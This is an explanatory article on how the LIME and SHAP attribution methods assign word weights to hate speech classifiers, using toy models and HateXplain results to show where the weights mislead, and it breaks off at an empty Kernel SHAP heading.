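# Word-level explanations of hate speech classifiers with LIME and SHAP: what they show and where they mislead

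## What do hate speech classifiers compute, and what is a word-level explanation of one?

A hate speech classifier is a model that takes a text, usually a social media post, and gives it a score for each of a few labels, such as "hateful" and "not hateful". Platforms use classifiers to find posts for removal or for review by a moderator, and social scientists use them to count hateful posts in collections too large to read. The classifier gives no explanation for its scores, but LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) are two popular methods for producing one afterwards. Each takes a classifier and a single text and gives every word a number, called a word weight, meant to measure how much that word moved the score towards the label or away from it. Software usually shows the weights as coloured highlighting over the text. How to interpret them depends on what the classifier computes.

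### From posts to scores

People label several thousand posts, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's parameters until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier therefore learns one dataset's version of hate speech, and datasets differ. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compares ten definitions, from bodies such as the United Nations and platforms such as YouTube, and finds that all of them include hostility aimed at people because of a protected group they belong to. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with "I hate women", which counts as hate speech, and "I hate oranges", which does not. Definitions agree less on which groups count as protected. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compares the definitions behind four English datasets.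 One excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual, while another covers any innate characteristic, actual or perceived.

Some datasets use two labels, but *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) uses three: hateful, offensive and normal. Offensive posts are abusive or vulgar but fall short of hate speech, and they are very common on social media. Large language models have trouble telling offensive posts from hateful ones too. When Paschalides and colleagues gave the HateXplain posts to GPT-6 Sol, a commercial language model, it labelled 42% of the offensive ones as hateful.

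The scores are probabilities that add up to 1. With three labels, the classifier normally picks the one with the highest score. With two, whoever runs the classifier compares the score for "hateful" with a threshold, often 0.5. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless posts but misses more hateful ones. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same decision. LIME and SHAP usually explain the score, not the decision, so a word can have a sizeable weight even if removing it wouldn't change the post's label.

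### Two kinds of classifier

The older kind of classifier is a bag-of-words model. It counts the words in a post and ignores their order, so "men hate women" and "women hate men" are the same input. Most versions use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies each word's count by a factor that is larger for rarer words. In the simplest form, the factor is log(N/n), where N is the number of posts in the training data and n is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every post therefore gets a factor of zero.

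Logistic regression then turns these values into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ is the TF-IDF value of the first word in the vocabulary, w₁ is the coefficient that training has found for it, and b is a constant. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that the post is hateful. Each word adds its own amount to it, whatever else the post contains. Anyone can therefore print the coefficients, sort them and see what the model has learned. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, did this with a model that they had trained on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with little moderation. Among the words with the highest coefficients they found enough names of groups, "muslim" and "black" among them, to draw up a list of twenty-five. They needed no explanation method for that. (Many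 practical systems also count short sequences of words or letters, each with its own coefficient, which brings back a little of the word order.)

BERT is a neural network that Google released in 2018 after training it to guess hidden words in a large body of English text. To turn it into a hate speech classifier, researchers add a small output layer and continue the training on labelled posts, which is called fine-tuning. The network splits a post into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and adds a special token at the front that doesn't stand for any word. In the version that Mathew and colleagues used, each token starts as a list of 768 numbers. Each of the network's twelve layers then recalculates every token's list using the lists of all the other tokens. Finally, the output layer computes weighted sums of the 768 numbers in the special token's list and converts them into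 the scores.

This output layer also has coefficients, but they apply to the 768 entries, each of which blends information from the whole post, so no coefficient belongs to "women". The word may raise the score in one sentence and hardly affect it in another, and this sensitivity to context is the reason for using BERT. BERT can perform substantially better than a bag-of-words model. In the Gab experiments of Kennedy and colleagues, the bag-of-words model had an F1 score of 59.6, while BERT scored 67.9 on average. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags.

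In 2026 both kinds of classifier still do about as well as prompted language models on data from the dataset they were trained on. Paschalides and colleagues report an F1 score, averaged over HateXplain's three labels, of 0.639 for TF-IDF with logistic regression, 0.629 for a smaller relative of BERT, and 0.604 for GPT-6 Sol. But they generalize poorly to other data. After training on HateXplain, the small BERT model scored 0.334 on a set of purpose-written test sentences, compared with 0.976 for GPT-6 Sol. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) also point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that a prompted model can take a new written policy at run time, whereas a trained classifier is tied to the labels it learned.

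### Explaining one prediction

LIME and SHAP are local attribution methods. They are local because each explanation covers one prediction for one text, whereas the coefficients of a logistic regression are the same for every post. They are attribution methods because they assign a number to each part of the input. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) writes a text x as tokens t₁ to tₙ, the classifier's probability for the label in question as f(x), and the numbers the attribution method returns as a₁ to aₙ. A token's number is positive if the token counts toward the label and negative if it counts against it.

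Some attribution methods use a network's gradients or attention weights. Wang and colleagues classify LIME and SHAP instead as perturbation methods. These run the classifier on many perturbations, or changed copies of the text, and use the scores to work out which words made the difference. They need no access to the model's parameters, so they work on a bag-of-words model, on BERT or on a commercial service that returns only a score. If each of the three words in "I hate women" can either stay or go, there are 2³ = 8 versions to try, including the original and the empty text. For a post of 23 words there are more than eight million. LIME and SHAP therefore usually test only a sample, and they differ largely in how they combine the results.

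Whatever is left in place of a removed word is called the baseline. Common choices are nothing, a mask token (the placeholder for a hidden word in BERT's first round of training) or another plausible word. The choice can change how important the removed word appears. A good classifier's score for "I hate women" should drop if "women" is replaced with "oranges", but it should stay roughly the same if the replacement is another protected group, which would make "women" look unimportant. Deletion avoids choosing a replacement but can leave fragments, such as "I women" when "hate" is deleted.

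Balkır and colleagues object to both simpler baselines. Deletion often produces text unlike anything in the training data (an out-of-distribution input), so the classifier's score may reflect how unusual the fragment is more than the loss of the word. The mask token appears in BERT's pretraining, but not in the labelled posts used to fine-tune the classifier. They instead used a language model to fill each gap with one to seven tokens, and trained it only on harmless posts so that the replacements would not add hatred. This gives more natural sentences but makes the explanation depend on a second model. A word's weight always compares the word with whatever replaced it, so no baseline is neutral.

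### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it.

A badly trained classifier might give a post a score of 0.9 whenever it contains the word "women" and ignore everything else. It would give "I hate women" 0.9, which happens to be right. An explanation that highlights only "women" would be faithful to the classifier, though most readers would find it odd because the hostility lies in "hate". An explanation that highlights both words would seem sensible to them but would be wrong about the classifier. It would also do more damage, because a moderator who believed it would have no reason to expect the classifier to flag "I admire women".

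Jacovi and Goldberg have the same worry about courts, where the worst case may be a judge who sees a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses two extreme examples to show the difference between faithful and convincing explanations. A printout of all the model's parameters would be entirely faithful but convince nobody, while a list of words that readers had picked out would convince everybody but have nothing to do with the model.

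When the highlighted words look strange, either the classifier is relying on strange words or the method has misdescribed a sensible classifier, and the highlighting alone cannot show which. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should have no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model reached its score would not need the explanation. They also see no point in asking whether a method is faithful, because any explanation short of the full computation leaves something out and will fail on some text. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and type of text, which researchers have since tried to measure.

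### HateXplain

Plausibility is easier to check if someone has recorded which words people consider decisive. HateXplain was the first benchmark dataset for hate speech to include this information. Mathew and colleagues collected posts from Twitter and Gab using a long list of abusive and hateful terms, so even the normal posts tend to contain suspicious-looking words. They removed reposts, duplicates and posts with links, pictures or videos. On the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, 621 people each tried the annotation task on 20 posts, and the researchers kept 253 of these annotators. Three annotators then labelled each post, and the majority decided its label.

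| Source | Hateful | Offensive | Normal | Undecided | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 708 | 2,328 | 5,770 | 249 | 9,055 |
| Gab | 5,227 | 3,152 | 2,044 | 670 | 11,093 |
| Both | 5,935 | 5,480 | 7,814 | 919 | 20,148 |

Mathew and colleagues left undecided posts, on which all three annotators chose different labels, out of their analysis. Gab supplied 88% of the hateful posts and Twitter 74% of the normal ones, so a classifier could gain some accuracy just by recognising how people write on Gab.

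When most annotators labeled a post hateful or offensive, two or three annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label, which are called the post's rationale. Rationales average about 5.5 tokens and posts in the dataset about 23, so annotators marked roughly a quarter of a typical post. The three most frequent content words in the hateful rationales, two slurs and an old spelling of "Muslims", appear in 30% of hateful posts. Normal posts have no rationale, so the dataset offers nothing to compare an explanation with when a classifier labels a post normal.

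The words that annotators highlight show why they chose a label, but give no information about any classifier. If LIME picks out the same words, its explanation is more plausible to people, but this doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the classifier.

### Two toy classifiers

Judging faithfulness directly requires a classifier whose workings are fully known. BERT, with its 110 million parameters, is too complex for this, but a toy model is simple enough. Model A gives a text a score of 0.9 if it contains both "hate" and "women", and 0.1 otherwise. Model B gives it 0.9 if it contains at least one of them, and 0.1 otherwise. Neither model's score depends on "I", so we can leave that word in place. With deletion as the baseline, "I hate women" then has four versions to consider.

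| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| I hate women | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| I hate | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| I women | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| I | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Model A comes closer to the usual definitions of hate speech, which require both hostility and a group. Model B would flag both "I hate oranges" and "I admire women". At a threshold of 0.5, deleting either word reverses Model A's decision, while Model B's score changes only if both are deleted.

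In both models the two words interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. A logistic regression that records only whether each word is present cannot reproduce either table, because it multiplies the odds by a fixed factor for each word. In Model A, adding "hate" to "I" leaves the odds at 1:9, and so does adding "women". Both factors would have to be 1, so the two words together could never raise the score to 0.9. In Model B, each word on its own raises the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. In a logistic regression, the two together would give odds of 729:1, or a probability of 0.9986, but Model B stays at 0.9.

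That matters for any method that assigns one number to each word. Jacovi and Goldberg note that highlighting rests on an assumption, which they do not endorse, that the parts of a text contribute independently of one another. Models A and B both violate this assumption, in opposite directions, yet both give the full text 0.9. If the explanation of that score were the same for both, it would not distinguish a classifier that gives a high score only when a text expresses hatred of a group from one that gives a high score for mentioning women.

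## How does LIME turn a classifier's outputs into word weights?

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME makes thousands of copies of a text with random words removed, then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score for each copy from the words that remain. The linear model's coefficients are the word weights. LIME relies on the classifier behaving simply on texts close to the original, even if the classifier is too complex to describe as a whole.

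Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The words that mattered most for one message included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a coincidence in the training data, and its accuracy did not reveal this. Hate speech researchers use LIME hoping to catch similar mistakes, such as a classifier that flags text because it names a group.

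### The algorithm

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does with a text that has d distinct words:

1. Draw a number s from 1 to d, with every number equally likely.
2. Pick s of the distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of them.
3. Run the classifier on what is left and record its score.
4. Calculate how close the copy is to the original.
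5. Repeat until there are 5,000 copies.
6. Fit a linear model to the 5,000 scores, counting closer copies more heavily, and report its coefficients.

Because every s is equally likely, a typical copy has lost about half its words, and one copy in d is completely empty.

Not all software follows the second step. ferret, a library for explaining transformer models, runs LIME on the model's tokens and treats each position separately, so two occurrences of "women" get two weights. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) mention in *Which LIME should I trust?* that some versions replace the word with a placeholder such as "UNK". Two studies that report "LIME weights" may therefore have used different baselines.

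Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of a text x as the model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the copies z. The classifier's score for a copy is f(z), and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words the copy still has. The linear model is g(z′) = β₀ + β₁z′₁ + … + β_d z′_d, and β₁ to β_d are the word weights. The factor π(z) is the copy's closeness to the original. The penalty Ω(g) limits how many words g may use. In practice the software first selects the words and then fits their coefficients. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around the standard software, sets the limit at ten words by default, so an uncoloured word in the highlighting may have had a modest weight and been narrowly left out.

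According to the LIME package's documentation, the fit uses ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero. Mardaoui and Garreau show that this effect is negligible with 5,000 copies and a few dozen words.

The closeness of a copy is

π = exp(−D² / 2ν²)

where D is the cosine distance between the copy's list of ones and zeros and the original's list, which is all ones. For a copy that has lost s of its d words, D works out as 1 − √(1 − s/d). The bandwidth ν controls how fast closeness falls as words disappear. The software multiplies distances by 100, so its default bandwidth of 25 corresponds to ν = 0.25. At that setting a copy that has lost a tenth of its words has a closeness of 0.98, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths has 0.02. Only the number of missing words matters. Deleting "I" takes a copy exactly as far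 from the original as deleting "hate".

### LIME on the two toy classifiers

Model A gives a score of 0.9 only when the text contains both "hate" and "women", while Model B does so when it contains either word. LIME can make seven different copies of "I hate women" by deleting words. It deletes one, two or three words with equal probability. There are three ways to delete one word and three ways to delete two, but only one way to delete all three, so the empty text makes up a third of the sample.

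| Copy | Share of sample | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| hate women | 1/9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| I women | 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| I hate | 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| I | 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| hate | 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| women | 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (empty) | 3/9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The calculation is simplest when all copies count equally, as they effectively do with a very large bandwidth. Each word then appears in a third of the sample and each pair of words in a ninth, so the presence of one word is uncorrelated with the presence of another. A word's coefficient is therefore the average score of the copies that contain it minus the average score of the copies that lack it.

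For Model A:

- "hate": (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 − 0.1 = 0.27, and the same for "women"
- "I": 0.1 − (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 3 × 0.1)/6 = −0.13

For Model B:

- "hate": 0.9 − (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 3 × 0.1)/6 = 0.53, and the same for "women"
- "I": (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 − (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 3 × 0.1)/6 = 0.13

LIME does distinguish the two models, but it gives "hate" twice as much weight in Model B as in Model A, even though deleting the word from the full text doesn't change Model B's score. This happens because most of the sample consists of very short fragments, where a single word is enough to raise that model's score.

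The weight on "I" is stranger, since neither model uses that word. Every copy is missing at least one word, so any copy of this three-word text that keeps "I" must be missing "hate" or "women", and Model A scores it 0.1. The only copy that Model A scores at 0.9 is "hate women". For Model B, the copies without "I" include all the empty ones, which lower their average score. Both effects come from the sampling and fade in longer texts, where a copy can keep all three of these words and lose a different one. By Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas, with a very large bandwidth, Model A's weight on an irrelevant word is −0.8/(d(d − 1)), where d is the number of distinct words, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d². In a post of ten distinct words, it is about −0.009.

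The same formulas give the weights for other settings:

| Distinct words | Bandwidth | "hate" and "women", Model A | "hate" and "women", Model B | Each other word, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | very large | 0.27 | 0.53 | −0.13 / +0.13 |
| 3 | default | 0.47 | 0.33 | −0.14 / +0.14 |
| 10 | very large | 0.39 | 0.41 | −0.01 / +0.01 |
| 10 | default | 0.52 | 0.28 | −0.01 / +0.01 |

With the default bandwidth, the order reverses and Model A has the larger weights. This is because the near-complete copies count for more, and in those copies removing either word lowers Model A's score but not Model B's. In the ten-word post with a very large bandwidth, the two explanations are almost identical, so a reader could not tell from the highlighting which model had produced the score.

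### What Mardaoui and Garreau proved

In every row of the last table, the weights of "hate" under the two models add up to 0.8, and the weights of the irrelevant words cancel. This follows from Mardaoui and Garreau's proof that, as the number of copies grows, LIME's weights converge to fixed values that are linear in the classifier and depend only on the classifier, the text and the settings. So if one classifier's score is the sum of two other classifiers' scores, the weight it gives each word is the sum of their weights for that word.

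They also showed that a model that only detects one word gets a weight of 1 on that word and 0 on all others. The scores of Models A and B add up to 0.2 plus 0.8 for each of the two words present, so their combined weights must be 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The result is more useful for a random forest, whose score is an average over many decision trees, because the forest's explanation is the average of its trees' explanations.

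LIME works well on simple decision trees. In one of their examples, the tree outputs 1 for a restaurant review that contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". Over 100 runs with default settings on a review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave large weights to the three words the tree uses and near-zero weights to the rest. The weights clustered around the values that the theory predicts. "Food", which is enough on its own for the tree to output 1, had more weight than the other two words.

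For a linear model on TF-IDF values, the weight of a word is approximately

1.36 × the word's coefficient × its TF-IDF value in the text

The factor is larger than 1 because the standard software rescales each text's TF-IDF values so that their squares add up to 1. Deleting some words therefore raises the values of those that remain. The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth and a text in which no single word dominates. In experiments, the rule also held at the default bandwidth, but it overstated the weights at a bandwidth of 0.05.

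This is reassuring for bag-of-words classifiers, but it doesn't apply exactly to the logistic regression that hate speech researchers usually train. In that model, the log-odds are linear in the TF-IDF values, but LIME normally explains the probability, which flattens near 0 and 1. If a post contains several slurs, deleting one may leave the probability close to 1, so LIME will give that slur a small weight even though its coefficient is large.

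The theorems about trees and linear models don't cover BERT, and Mardaoui and Garreau leave more complex models to future work. When LIME explains a table of numbers, it provably gives zero weight to any column that the model ignores. They could not prove the same for text, even for simple models, and the weight on "I" in the toy example shows that it isn't true in general.

### Choosing the bandwidth

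Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and are not satisfied with the default. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative weight at a bandwidth of ν = 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The documentation for ELI5, another explanation package, also warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations.

Both answers are valid, but they cover different changes to the post. A small bandwidth shows how the score changes after small edits, while a large one also takes in what happens when most of the post is removed. A moderator who wants to know whether a single word tipped the decision needs a small bandwidth. But a small bandwidth makes most of the 5,000 copies count for almost nothing, so the fit depends on the few that remain.

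To ensure that the weights are within a given distance of their limit, Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee requires the number of copies to grow in proportion to d⁹ and to e^(10/ν²), where d is the number of distinct words and ν is the bandwidth. Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies the requirement by 512. At the default bandwidth, the second factor alone is e¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁶⁹, which is impossible to meet in practice. This is a worst-case bound, though, and it looks far too pessimistic. With 5,000 copies, the theory's predictions were as accurate for a text with 52 distinct words as for one with 29. The bound therefore doesn't help in choosing the number of copies, which has to be found by measurement.

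### Variation between runs

Two runs of LIME on the same post and classifier produce different weights because they draw different copies. Ribeiro and colleagues described their method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies have little influence, but *Green LIME* (2025) warns that a feature can have a positive effect in one run and a negative one in the next.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on individual newsgroup messages and counted how often each word made the top three. For one message about encryption, LIME picked the same three words every time: "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For another message from the same pair of newsgroups, it picked mostly uninformative words. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time overall, so neither its accuracy nor one good explanation is evidence that the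 next explanation will make sense.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested LIME on BERT and two closely related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They varied the number of copies between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. Average similarity was 82% and 84% on two collections, but only 71.5% on film reviews. Similarity was lower for longer texts, and for the film reviews, small changes in the number of copies made a large difference below about 4,000. They also criticise earlier studies for using just 500 copies, which makes LIME look less stable than it is at its default. Most social media posts are much shorter than film reviews, so the default is probably adequate for many of them, but it can require a lot of computation for long documents. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability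 of a deep abstaining classifier*, had used LIME on cancer pathology reports in earlier work, but noted how much computation stable results required and switched to a method based on gradients.

Anyone can measure the variation for a particular post by running LIME several times with everything fixed except the random seed. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME for images, uses a formula that works equally well for words:

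consistency = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ ρ(a, b)

Here R is the number of runs, ρ(a, b) is the Spearman rank correlation between the weights from runs a and b, and the sum covers every pair of runs, so ten runs give 45 pairs. A value of 1 means every run ranked the words in the same order.

For text, the correlation between runs can be low even when the important words keep their ranks, because a post usually has many words with weights near zero that swap places at random. Reporting the average and range of each highlighted word's weight as well is more informative. A fixed seed makes an explanation repeatable by reusing the same random sample, but it doesn't reduce the error. Using more copies does, but halving the error takes about four times as many.

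A short post has few enough possible copies to score them all. A text with 12 distinct words has only 4,095, fewer than LIME draws by default. Scoring each copy once and counting it in proportion to its probability of being drawn and its closeness to the original would take less computation and give word weights with no sampling noise.

### The error of the linear fit

Perfectly repeatable weights can still describe the classifier badly. Models A and B are not linear, so a linear explanation cannot match them exactly, however many copies LIME uses. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) illustrates this in experiments that compare LIME with two alternatives. With enough samples, the estimation error nearly vanishes, leaving the error of describing the model with five coefficients. On all four of the paper's benchmarks, both alternatives were more accurate with 100 samples than LIME was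 with 100,000.

The LIME package returns two numbers that help to detect a bad fit. One is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the linear model reproduces. In the toy example with equally weighted copies, R² is 0.56 for Model A and 0.83 for Model B. The other is the linear model's prediction for the original text, which should be close to the classifier's actual score. Both toy classifiers give "I hate women" 0.9, but the linear model predicts 0.46 for Model A and 1.34 for Model B, which is too high to be a probability. With the default bandwidth, the predictions are closer, at 0.63 and 1.17.

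Model B shows why R² is not enough on its own. The linear model is far off on the one text it is supposed to explain, even though its R² is a respectable 0.83. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that no faithful linear explanation may exist when a classifier is highly non-linear close to the text, and they suggested estimating how well the linear model fits and showing users the result. Coloured highlighting doesn't show this, so anyone who publishes LIME weights should also report R² and the linear model's error on the explained text.

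### Attempts to stabilise LIME

Knab and colleagues sort the many variants of LIME into five categories, including stability, by the problems they address. They point out that the problems are connected, because a more stable explanation often takes more computation. In 2026, researchers have tried to improve the choice of copies, the linear model and the replacement text.

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, choose the copies deliberately. Their method, EAGLE, keeps a running estimate of how uncertain each weight is and picks copies that are both close to the original and likely to reduce the uncertainty most. EAGLE was more reproducible across runs than several earlier variants. It also reports an uncertainty for every weight, which would be a clear improvement on bare highlighting. But they tested it on tables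 and images, not text, and their guarantee assumes that the classifier is linear apart from random noise, so it would not cover Models A and B.

Another response is to replace the linear model. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) argues that the fitted model must be flexible enough to follow the classifier's local behaviour. A small decision tree could reproduce Model A exactly by checking for "hate" and then for "women". The explanation would then be a rule instead of one weight per word.

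In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) study hate speech directly and criticise LIME for the broken sentences it creates by deleting words. Their method uses a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill the gaps with fluent text. It makes only 20 altered copies of each post. In half of them, the new words are meant to preserve the classifier's label, and in the rest they are meant to push the classifier towards a different one. An earlier method, LLiMe, uses a language model to paraphrase the whole post. It failed on 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrasing of hateful text.

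Mihaila and colleagues compared the methods on a BERT-based classifier, using 50 HateXplain posts that it had correctly labelled as hateful or offensive. They measured how often a word that annotators had marked as a reason for their label ranked above an unmarked word. Random ranking would score 0.5. LIME-LLM scored 0.627 and ordinary LIME scored 0.336.

This does not establish that fluent replacements make LIME more faithful, because agreement with human annotators measures plausibility. The language model also has its own learned associations between words and hate, which could raise the agreement whatever the classifier does. The score for ordinary LIME is suspicious too, since it is well below chance. Mihaila and colleagues give LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but the default for text is 25. At 0.75, a copy of a 23-word post that lacks two words would have a closeness of about 0.00000002,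 so LIME would in effect ignore everything except single deletions. If they used that value, they compared their method with a badly weakened version of LIME.

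## How does SHAP divide a prediction among the words?

LIME takes its word weights from a fitted linear model, whereas SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from a rule for dividing the score. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) took this rule from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the words, and the winnings are the difference between the classifier's score for the full text and its score when every word is hidden.

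### The average over all orders

A word's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's score when that word is restored to the sentence. The calculation starts with every word hidden and restores them one at a time, each in its original position. The change from restoring a word depends on which words are already visible, so the average covers every possible order.

"I hate women" has six orders. Model A gives 0.9 only if both "hate" and "women" are present, Model B gives 0.9 if either is, and both otherwise give 0.1. With deletion as the baseline, "hate" changes their scores as follows:

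| Order of return | "hate" adds, Model A | "hate" adds, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| I, hate, women | 0 | 0.8 |
| I, women, hate | 0.8 | 0 |
| hate, I, women | 0 | 0.8 |
| hate, women, I | 0 | 0.8 |
| women, I, hate | 0.8 | 0 |
| women, hate, I | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two words affect the score in the same way in each model, so "women" also gets 0.4. "I" never changes the score, so it gets exactly 0, whereas LIME gave it a small weight. These values and the 0.1 for the empty text add up to the full score of 0.9.

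The usual formula groups together the orders that give the same result:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of words, the sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i, and v(S) is the classifier's score when only the words in S are visible. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S return before word i. With three words, this share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single word and 1/3 for the pair. In Model A, "hate" adds 0.8 only if "women" is already there, with or without "I", so its value is 0.8 × (1/6 + 1/3) = 0.4.

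### Equal values for opposite classifiers

SHAP explains Models A and B identically, although only B flags every mention of women. In each order, all the credit goes to whichever of the two words returns second in Model A, and to whichever returns first in Model B. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so its average credit is the same in both models. Adding irrelevant words to the post doesn't make the explanations differ, because those words don't affect which of the two comes first.

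SHAP does expose some bad classifiers. If a classifier flags every mention of women and ignores all other words, "women" gets 0.8 and "hate" gets 0. The values are misleading for Model B because either "women" or "hate" alone is enough for it to flag a text.

The interaction between the two words distinguishes the models. It equals the score of the full text, minus the scores with each word deleted separately, plus the score with both deleted. Model A gives 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8, and Model B gives 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. A positive result means that the words add more to the score together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that their effects overlap. Lundberg and Lee called estimating such interactions a promising next step, but ordinary SHAP highlighting does not show them.

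Something similar happens with real classifiers. Balkır and colleagues ran SHAP on two BERT-based classifiers they had trained on different datasets of abusive posts. In openly hateful test sentences, the word "Muslims" had an average weight of 0.39 in the first classifier and 0.37 in the second. Yet the first flagged 78% of neutral or friendly sentences about Muslims, and the second flagged 22%.

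In their user study, Lundberg and Lee described a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide the 2 points between the symptoms. Each symptom adds 5 if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. The most common human answer agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods in the study. Both Shapley values are positive even though curing either symptom would raise the score from 2 to 5. If the score for both symptoms were 0, both Shapley values would be 0.

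*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for features that are relevant to a prediction and non-zero for irrelevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this happens for arbitrarily many true-or-false classifiers. Both papers judge relevance by whether a feature helps to fix the prediction, whatever values the others take. Shapley values average over contexts and were not designed to measure relevance in this sense. The objection does not invalidate SHAP's arithmetic, but it does undermine the common assumption that a large weight means the word decided the prediction.

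### What the uniqueness theorem guarantees

The main argument for SHAP is a theorem about three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the base value, which is the score with every word hidden, plus all the word weights equals the classifier's score for the text.
- **Missingness:** an input that is missing from the original text gets a weight of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the classifier changes so that a word adds at least as much as before, whichever other words are present, the word's weight does not fall.

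Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that add up one number per word, only Shapley values have all three properties. With its usual settings, LIME violates local accuracy, consistency, or both. For example, its linear models for the two toy classifiers did not match the score of the full text.

Local accuracy guarantees that the SHAP sum matches the model's score only for the full text and the blank one, not for texts with some of the words removed. For "I hate", the SHAP values add up to 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, but Model A gives that text 0.1 and Model B gives it 0.9.

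*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) states the theorem with a different set of properties, which makes the proof easier to follow. A word that never affects the score gets zero, interchangeable words get equal weights, and the weights add up to the total. These three properties determine the weights for any classifier that, like Model A, responds only when every word in some set is present, because the words in the set must share the total equally. The fourth property, linearity, requires the weights for a sum of classifiers to be the sum of their weights. Any table of scores is a combination of these all-or-nothing classifiers, so linearity determines the weights in every other case. Model B, for example, adds 0.8 for "hate" and 0.8 for "women", then subtracts 0.8 when both are present. The subtraction takes 0.4 from each word, leaving each with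 a weight of 0.4.

Linearity is the property most open to doubt. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other properties. Linearity suits a logistic regression in log-odds, where each word adds its own amount. The paper's counterexample is a model that multiplies its inputs. If the inputs are independent and average zero, every input gets an equal share of the output, even if one is far larger than the rest. These shares don't show that the inputs work only in combination.

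The theorem also depends on v(S), the classifier's score when some words are hidden. Only one set of weights satisfies the properties for a given v(S), but the theorem doesn't specify how to define it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several definitions in use and find that they produce very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That is slightly too harsh, because the theorem still rules out other ways of dividing up a given v. But two people can both apply Shapley's rule correctly and publish different weights for the same post if they define v(S) differently.

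*Explainability of Hate Speech Detection Models* (Mosca, 2020) compared the theory behind several methods for explaining text classifiers, including LIME, and recommended the SHAP family on mathematical grounds.

### Kernel SHAP and Linear SHAP

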